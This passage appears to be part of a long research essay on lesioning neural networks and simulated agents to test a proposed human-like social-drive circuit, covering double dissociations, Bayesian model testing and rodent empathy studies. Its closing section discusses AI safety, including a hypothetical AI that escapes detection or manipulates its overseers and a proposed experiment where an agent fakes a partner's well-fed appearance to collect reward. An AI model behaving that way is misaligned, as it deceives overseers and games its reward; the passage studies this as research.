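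Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, went further and obtained opposite deficits from a network with no module for either abstract or concrete words. He was modelling two patients, one who read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, and another who read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. The network learned 40 words, whose meanings it represented with 98 features, such as "has legs". Concrete words had more features than abstract words.

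One set of the network's connections carried information from the letters towards the meaning. Another connected the meaning units to "clean-up" units, which corrected an approximate meaning until it matched a real word. Cutting connections in the first set mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete ones. The network used both sets for every word, but it relied more on the clean-up units for concrete words, which have many features, and more on the first set for abstract words.

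Bullinaria thinks that Plaut's result differs from the classical view mostly in terminology. The two sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so one could loosely call them modules. This is fair, but the difference matters to anyone building a circuit, because a programmer who took the patients' scores as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words would write a program quite unlike Plaut's network.

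Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, removed the intermediate layers to leave less room for specialisation. Their network had only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words and copied each ten times to make 100 simulated patients. They then cut between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections in one place.

After connections between letters and meanings were cut, most of the simulated patients did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage to these same connections some showed the opposite pattern. Cutting connections among the meaning units nearly always hurt concrete words more. The averages therefore showed a division of labour between the two sets of connections, which a comparison of just two patients could easily have missed.

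Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small, which makes opposite patterns easy to find. Some of their cases would probably fail Crawford and Garthwaite's requirement that the difference be unusually large compared with controls.

### Opposite deficits by chance

If damage is partly random, a researcher who examines enough patients will eventually find two with opposite deficits. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) measured how large an effect chance could have. They trained a network with 200 hidden units, the units between input and output, to produce English plurals and past tenses. Then they damaged the same trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3 per cent of its connections.

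Equally severe damage produced widely varying results. Most of the damaged networks had moderate deficits, but at the extremes, some kept most of their irregular nouns and lost many regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett argue that case studies come disproportionately from these extremes because doctors write up striking patients rather than typical ones.

The number of test items probably explains some of the spread. The test had 824 regular verbs but only 26 irregular nouns, of which the undamaged network got 20 right. If damage left a 70 per cent chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, scores would typically vary by about 9 percentage points on the irregular nouns and by less than 2 on the regular verbs. Plunkett and Bandelow (2006), in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, later confirmed that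 small test batteries make chance double dissociations more likely, and concluded that such dissociations should otherwise be extremely rare.

Juola and Plunkett also chose to damage the network when it was performing worst in training, because they expected it to be most sensitive then. A fully trained network might have varied less. Their experiment shows that chance can produce a double dissociation, but we cannot infer from it how many published ones arose that way.

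The same precaution applies to social agents. The score of an agent that helps half the time will typically vary by about 11 percentage points in a test with 20 chances to help, and by about 2 points in a test with 500. Longer tests are easy to run on agents, but they tire patients.

### Small networks exaggerate the effect

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to copy strings of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all 0 or all 1. This gave 224 strings that followed the copying rule and 32 exceptions. The network had 16 hidden units, about twice the minimum it needed.

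| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Both pairs meet the criterion that each case outperforms the other on one task. But Bullinaria and Chater point out that a few units strongly influenced the output without performing any identifiable function. The results reflected the importance of those units, not separate modules for rules and exceptions.

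Each output depends on a sum of contributions from hidden units. If the contributions are +5, −4 and +1, the total is +2, and losing the first changes it to −3, which reverses the answer. When a hundred small contributions add up to the same total, losing one hardly matters. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on a similar task. Many single contributions were larger than their total in the smaller network, but very few were in the larger one.

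As networks grow, the apparent double dissociations turn into single ones, in which regular items survive damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria suggests that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid misleading double dissociations. An agent playing a simple food-sharing game could easily have too few, so an experimenter should repeat the lesions in a larger version to check whether the dissociation persists.

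Using a large network does not fully prevent this problem. As damage increases, networks retain what they learned best the longest, and they learn regular or frequent items best. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Carefully chosen amounts of two kinds of damage could produce a double dissociation that passed the stricter test.

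For a social agent, the equivalent of word frequency is how often it has each kind of encounter. An agent that learns mostly among friends gets far more practice at sympathy than at schadenfreude. If an experimenter adds noise to its learned network, schadenfreude may disappear first, even if both feelings come from the same circuit. The experimenter should therefore equalise the numbers of friendly and hostile encounters before concluding anything from which feeling disappears first.

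Networks do sometimes specialise, and lesioning can reveal this. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task and removed each of the 16 hidden units in turn. On average, 4.75 units per network hurt the exceptions more when removed, and 3.9 hurt the rule more. In the network they analysed in detail, the units whose removal hurt one type of string more generally encoded something relevant to that type, and removing units with no clear role did little harm.

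The lesions were less informative in a second task, which used logic problems. Removing one unit impaired performance only on problems of the form "if … then", although the unit also responded to problems of the form "not both … and". Other units could evidently compensate for its loss on those problems. A lesion identifies the tasks that require a part, but may miss others to which it contributes.

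### What the inference can still support

Davies defends double dissociation as an inference to the best available explanation and denies that it was ever meant as a proof. In this view, researchers infer separate components from patients' impairments just as scientists in other fields infer causes from incomplete evidence. The artificial networks added rival explanations, which researchers now have to compare with the modular one, but did not refute the method.

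I find no conflict between this and the sceptics' results, since a rival explanation can be possible without being likely.

Chater, who helped to build two of the counterexamples, takes a similar position, rejecting double dissociation as a general rule for uncovering the mind's structure but pointing out that even a single dissociation can count against a particular model. For example, patients like WB, who can still read real words aloud but not invented ones, are hard to explain with some network models of reading.

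Averaging deals with much of the problem of chance. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, recommend damaging a network many times at each level of severity and reporting the mean. Juola and Plunkett suggest that networks may be better evidence than patients about how mental processes break down, because researchers can damage the same network repeatedly but see each patient's injury only once.

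Averages can still mislead if they depend on what the network learned. Guest and colleagues re-created a model of how people name animals and man-made objects. In the original study, adding noise to the connections impaired animal naming more than object naming, while cutting connections impaired both. They reproduced this with one set of training items, but with an older set made for the same model, cutting connections impaired object naming more than animal naming. An experimenter should therefore train agents in several environments and trust only the dissociations that appear in most of them.

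Some of these objections don't apply to the double dissociation between callous and autistic boys in Jones and colleagues' study. Each group did better than the other on one measure, and the scores are group averages rather than results from two remarkable cases. The two conditions are therefore unlikely to be milder and more severe forms of one deficit. The dissociation is weaker evidence about which components differ, because both conditions develop in childhood.

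### One circuit, two social drives

An experimenter who deletes a hand-written term from Byrnes's formula knows exactly what was removed. It is harder to work out which circuits produce compassion and approval-seeking by studying people who differ in them.

Experience alone could create the difference. Suppose two agents have the same undamaged circuit, and that pleasing a friend always brings a social reward of 0.8. Each agent learns separately what it is worth to please a friend who is watching and to help one who will never know who did it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, the estimate after n experiences is

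Q = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The first agent has 50 experiences of pleasing a friend who is watching and five of helping in secret, so its estimates are 0.80 and 0.33. The second agent's history and estimates are swapped. If each act takes 0.5 units of effort, the first agent seeks approval but does not help in secret, and the second does the reverse. This double dissociation passes the stricter test, even though neither agent is damaged and both drives come from one circuit. The numbers are illustrative, and Byrnes does not make this calculation.

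A similar pair of people would therefore not refute the single circuit. An experimenter could test whether experience explains the gap by giving both agents 50 experiences of each kind, which would bring all four estimates to 0.80. If a gap remained, it might come from separate circuits, but it might also come from differences in the detectors' sensitivity, as in Byrnes's example of Phoebe.

Lower arousal is a less likely explanation for opposite profiles, in which each of two people has one drive that is stronger than the other person's. Arousal multiplies every social reward, so it acts like the shared resource in the classical argument. Two people with opposite profiles must therefore differ in something besides arousal.

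Simulation could also show how often a single circuit would produce such people. An experimenter could raise 1,000 agents with the single circuit, vary their experiences and the sensitivity of their detectors over a realistic range, and count how many pairs differ as much as the patients do. If many pairs do, we should expect such patients even if there is only one circuit. If almost none do, the patients' dissociation is a serious objection to the single-circuit proposal, provided that the simulated experiences varied enough to include lives like theirs.

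## How far a match supports a circuit specification

When a damaged agent scores like a patient, the match supports the agent's circuit only if a wrong circuit would probably have scored differently. In their influential 2000 paper, *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler argued that psychologists often overlook this. They wrote that theories with adjustable settings gain credence by fitting data closely, yet no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. They said that readers also need to know what the theory could not have fitted, how precise the data are and whether other results were likely.

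Two circuits might both fit the patients perfectly even though one gave the observed pattern a much higher probability in advance. Suppose the first circuit can produce 32 of the 64 possible patterns of lost and spared abilities on six tests, depending on its settings, and we don't know in advance which settings are right. It then gives each of those 32 patterns a probability of about 1/32, only twice what guessing would give. If the second circuit has fixed settings and gives a single pattern a probability of 0.8, it does about 51 times better than guessing when that pattern occurs.

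Imprecise clinical data make a match even easier. For example, given Song's results for forensic and psychiatric samples, a circuit would pass whether it predicted a modest theory-of-mind deficit in psychopathy or no deficit.

Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, adds that a match supports a theory only if a mismatch was plausible, not merely possible. For example, an agent with low arousal would match psychopathy poorly if it could not navigate, but nobody expects low arousal to impair navigation, so a normal navigation score does not support the circuit. Vanpaemel proposes writing down which results are plausible before taking the data into account.

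### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change a reader's mind:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the circuit is right ÷ probability if the rival is right)

Suppose a reader gives Byrnes's circuit a 20 per cent chance of being right and gives the other 80 per cent to a rival design in which a single number sets how much the agent cares about others. The odds on the circuit are then 1 to 4. Both designs explain psychopathy, the circuit by low arousal and the rival by a low value of that number. The probabilities in the table are invented.

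| Finding in people with psychopathy | If Byrnes's circuit is right | If the rival is right | Ratio | Belief in the circuit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They recognise distress but help less | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% |
| They also enjoy an enemy's misfortune less, by the amount predicted | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 76% |
| Or they do not enjoy it less by that amount | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 10% |

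Both designs predict the first finding, so it barely changes the odds between them. Confirming the prediction about enemies would change the odds a great deal, because arousal multiplies both spite and sympathy in Byrnes's circuit, so they should fall together, while nothing in the rival design links the two. The prediction is also risky, because weak evidence from Decety's brain scans suggests that psychopaths may get more pleasure from other people's pain.

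The table multiplies the ratios together, which is valid only if the findings are independent once we know which design is right. For example, two answers to the same questionnaire would not be independent.

Doubts about the clinical facts weaken the evidence further. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the finding about enemies comes from a flawed study that was equally likely to produce the opposite result. The ratio then falls from 12 to about 3, and belief in the circuit rises to 45 per cent instead of 76.

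### Matches that come too easily

A model tuned to match a disorder has no chance of failing to match it. Van Dijk and Treur chose settings that would make their simulated psychopath steal the wallet, so the theft is not evidence for their model.

A match can also mislead if the experimenter chooses the profile after seeing the results. Damaging each of seven parts and comparing the results with three conditions gives 21 possible matches. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of arising by luck, there would be a 66 per cent chance of at least one match.

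Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, distinguish theory-testing research from discovery-oriented research, in which a theory suggests where to look for supporting effects but does not strongly imply any particular one. Damaging each part of a circuit to see what happens is discovery-oriented, and is a reasonable way to begin if the experimenter then tests any match on new agents and new patient data.

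Much simpler designs can match equally well, and this is the hardest problem to avoid. In the prisoner's dilemma study by Albarracin and colleagues, a single number, concern for the partner, was enough to separate knowing from caring, with no gate, arousal signal or friend/enemy parameter.

Byrnes's formula, g · a · f · p, reduces to the simpler design in a narrow enough test. With one companion in one unchanging situation, everything except p (the other person's apparent pleasure) multiplies to a constant, which plays the same role as the concern number. An experimenter can separate the factors only by varying the companions, who must include friends and enemies, some who matter a lot and some who matter little, and some who are out of sight.

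Some kinds of damage are impossible to tell apart from behaviour alone. Albarracin and colleagues also tried separate weights for an agent's own payoff and its partner's. Multiplying both weights by the same number produced exactly the same moves as making the agent's choices more consistent by that factor. An agent that cares half as much about everything therefore behaves like one with normal concerns that chooses more erratically. If arousal amplifies every reward, as one version of Byrnes's theory proposes, low arousal would look like erratic choice in an agent that chooses this way.

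### When the agent does not match

A mismatch is also ambiguous. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues give the example of using a game to test whether coffee makes people alert. If coffee drinkers do worse, the theory may be wrong, or the game may be a poor measure of alertness, since coffee makes some people jittery. Philosophers call background assumptions, such as the assumption that the game measures alertness, a theory's "protective belt", because a defender can always blame one of them instead of the theory.

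A lesion study makes at least three such assumptions: that the learning algorithm, the environment and the clinical data are all good enough. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and a fault in any of them spoils the match. Even a correct circuit would then fail to match 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). If a wrong circuit fails 95 per cent of the time, a mismatch only about halves the odds that the circuit is correct. If each assumption instead had a 95 per cent chance of holding, a mismatch would cut those odds by a factor of more than six.

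The experimenter can check whether the learning algorithm affects the result by training the same circuit with a different algorithm. Byrnes has in mind agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. A simpler agent that learns only which actions lead to reward might never react to the thought of an absent friend, even if its circuit is accurate.

The environment is harder to check because human social instincts have always developed in a human body and a human culture, and a simulated grid with a food tile has no equivalent of either. Intact agents should at least show the healthy version of whatever the test measures. A mismatch with clinical data should count heavily only when the clinical finding comes from large or pooled samples.

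Experimenters are more likely to look for faults in the setup after a mismatch than after a match. A fair rule would require them to apply any repair to every condition and then repeat the tests the circuit had already passed. For example, replacing the environment because the Williams agent failed might undo a match with psychopathy.

### Making the test severe

The experimenter should choose the settings that Byrnes leaves open so that intact agents behave like healthy people, then freeze the code before simulating any damage. Researchers could also test the proposal on healthy people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he thinks differences in the strength of innate drives can help explain personality, and he wants to compare his ideas with the large literature on it. If arousal multiplies all four social rewards, people with strong sympathy for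 friends should also tend to take strong pleasure in an enemy's misfortune, other things being equal. Byrnes does not draw this conclusion, but researchers could check it in samples far larger than any group of patients.

Each disorder should then require only one change to the frozen circuit, and one finding should set the size of that change. For psychopathy, this leaves little to test the circuit against at present. The loss of affective empathy sets the size of the change, and nearly any rival circuit would predict the other firm findings, that theory of mind and planning mostly survive. A severe test needs better data on approval-seeking, spite and fear.

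A single change to the social circuit can explain the friendliness seen in Williams syndrome but not the fears. The experimenter should state this limit beforehand and not add a second change when the fears fail to appear.

Ideally, a team would hold back a whole condition, for example by developing its method on psychopathy and Williams syndrome and then predicting the effects of amygdala damage. But anyone qualified to build the model has probably read about SM, so the safest test would use data that nobody has collected yet. The team could publish its predictions and ask clinicians to test them. It should run the single-number rival through the same steps and concentrate on the tests where the two designs disagree.

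### Silencing neurons in mice and rats

Researchers who work with rodents can choose which neurons an animal loses, a choice clinicians don't have with patients. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected mice in the back of the neck with melittin, the main pain-causing substance in bee venom. The injured mice could not lick the spot themselves, but their cagemates groomed them and licked it. The cagemates did this less if the injection included a local anaesthetic, or if they had been given a drug that blocks their own stress response. Sharing the injured mouse's stress therefore seems to help motivate the care.

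The researchers then destroyed neurons in the central-medial amygdala that respond to the hormone vasopressin. These mice took longer to start comforting an injured cagemate, did less of it, and showed less preference for being near a cagemate in pain. They performed normally on tests of anxiety, general sociability and interest in new mice. Activating the same neurons with light made mice groom uninjured cagemates.

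These neurons receive vasopressin from the hypothalamus and send signals to the ventral tegmental area, part of the brain's reward system. Byrnes expects social drives to have dedicated circuits in the hypothalamus, and the drive to spend time with others to be separate from sympathy. The results fit both expectations. They don't fit a design with one general "sociability" setting, because the damage reduced comforting but not sociability.

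Other results fit his formula less well. A friend's pain makes p negative, so under the formula an agent that cannot help has a reason to keep away. But Geng's mice chose to spend more time near a cagemate in pain, even when a wire cylinder around the cagemate allowed only sniffing and nose contact. Stimulating the connection from the amygdala to the reward system was also pleasant in itself, since mice sought out the place where they received it. The formula may need a separate reward for giving comfort.

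Switching on the neurons did not make the mice fight, which is relevant to how Byrnes's friendly and hostile drives are related. In a footnote to the 2026 post, he says that calling the four drives unified is a bit of an exaggeration. He still thinks that sympathy and approval come from the same circuits, but suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies. If so, a lesion could abolish sympathy but spare spite, while damage to a part they share would abolish both. Unless he specifies in advance which cells a lesion affects, either result could fit his proposal.

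Geng's experiment is also hard to reconcile with human amygdala damage. The mice gave less comfort after losing one type of neuron in part of the amygdala, yet 21 patients with amygdala damage were about as willing to empathise as other people. The mice lost their neurons as adults, while some patients lose the amygdala over many years, and being willing to empathise is different from giving comfort. A circuit that explained both results without extra adjustments would have passed a demanding test.

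In the mouse experiment, stimulating the neurons made solitary mice perform licking movements, so destroying these neurons may have impaired the action as well as the motive. Impaired licking would not explain the weaker preference for a cagemate in pain, however. It is also unclear from the tests whether the damaged mice still recognised the pain, so the experiment cannot distinguish a failure to recognise pain from a failure to care about it. Geng and colleagues urge caution in applying the findings to people.

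Care for adults may depend on the same neurons as care for the young. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a 2026 Nature paper by Fangmiao Sun and colleagues on the medial preoptic area, a region involved in parenting. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, and silencing neurons that had been active around pups reduced the comforting. If people are similar, an agent that loses sympathy for its companions should also neglect infants. Byrnes's formula is compatible with this because it treats infants like anyone else, but the single-number rival is compatible too, so the finding mainly counts against designs with an entirely separate drive for offspring.

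For Byrnes's circuit to read another person's feelings, the same concept of displeasure must be active for one's own feelings and for someone else's. *Cortical regulation of helping behaviour towards others in pain* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the responding neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of mice reacted either to the animal's own pain or to a cagemate's, but not to both. This gives no support to a shared signal in that region, but it does not refute Byrnes, since some neurons did respond to both and the concept could be stored elsewhere.

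Zhang and colleagues also found that mice licked a cagemate's injury but merely groomed one stressed by restraint. The two states activated largely different neurons. The single signal p does not distinguish pain from stress, so either an agent would have to learn from experience which response helps, or the circuit would need a second signal.

In the experiment closest to removing p, Cox, Kearns and colleagues (2022) inhibited the anterior insula in rats that could help a distressed companion (*The role of the anterior insula during targeted helping behavior*). The rats helped less, and their companions made more distress calls, but social exploration did not seem to change. Byrnes thinks the insula is one place the predictor behind p might be. An agent without that predictor should show the same pattern if it has a separate reward for company.

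### Whether an AI built with the circuit would be safe

Even if a circuit passes these tests and readers become fairly confident that it resembles the human one, they would need a separate argument to conclude that an advanced AI built with it would be safe.

Byrnes gives two arguments for building human-like AIs in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. First, he argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs should be able to as well, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. Second, a human template lets designers use human experience to anticipate what could go wrong. Both arguments depend on the AI copying humans accurately in the ways that matter, and lesion tests provide evidence of whether it does. The tests could also show what else an agent loses when designers depart from the template, for instance by leaving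 out the hostile drives.

However, resembling a human is a low standard. Byrnes says that some people are making the world's problems worse, and he does not want an AI with teenage angst or bloodlust. He also expects sympathy to become dangerous in a very powerful agent. An AI that wanted only to maximise people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks approval reward counteracts this in humans by producing pride, a self-image and respect for other people's wishes.

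The main question is whether that restraint would survive a great imbalance of power, which Byrnes explores through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people behave well partly because they might get caught. An AI far more capable than its overseers could be sure of escaping detection, or could brainwash them into admiring it. The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest when nobody would know, and can even care how they would look to a cartoon character. Byrnes concludes that such motives can withstand an imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

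Lesion studies of these three conditions provide almost no evidence about whether an AI would stay honest once it had more power than the people around it. Patients have roughly as much power as the people around them, and tests of face recognition, conditioning and sharing money do not measure pride in honesty. Byrnes doubts that approval from particular people would be enough to teach an AI to be honest, because seeming honest is easier to learn. He is more hopeful about an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. That drive is not part of the compassion/spite circuit, so a perfect match with every patient would not test it.

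The circuit in the AI might also differ from the one in the experiment. Byrnes leans towards having programmers find and label the AI's concepts of human emotions, rather than having the AI learn to read people's feelings from its own. He also suggests using video classifiers to choose whose approval it wants. Each substitution could introduce faults that the lesion study could not have revealed.

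A rough calculation shows how little a match might change an estimate of safety. Suppose a reader thinks an AI with an accurate copy of the circuit has a 15 per cent chance of being safe, and one with an inaccurate copy has a 5 per cent chance. If a series of matches raises the probability that the copy is accurate from 20 to 76 per cent, as in the worked example, the chance of safety rises from 7 to about 13 per cent. These inputs are guesses. Someone who thought an AI with an accurate copy was 80 per cent likely to be safe would see a rise from 20 to 62 per cent, so the value of a match depends heavily on the answer to the pessimist.

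Safety doesn't strictly require resemblance either. A developer could use a circuit whose damaged versions match no patient, provided it behaved well, but human experience would then be a poorer guide to how it might fail.

Simulations could test one part of the pessimist's argument. In Yoshida and Man's later experiments, an agent judges its partner's hunger from a display. An experimenter could add an action that changes the display to make the partner look well fed without feeding it. This action would earn the same social reward as feeding and leave the agent with more to eat. An undamaged agent that had behaved normally in every clinical test might well learn to use it. Making the action available only late in training would show whether habits formed among equals survive once the agent gains this power.
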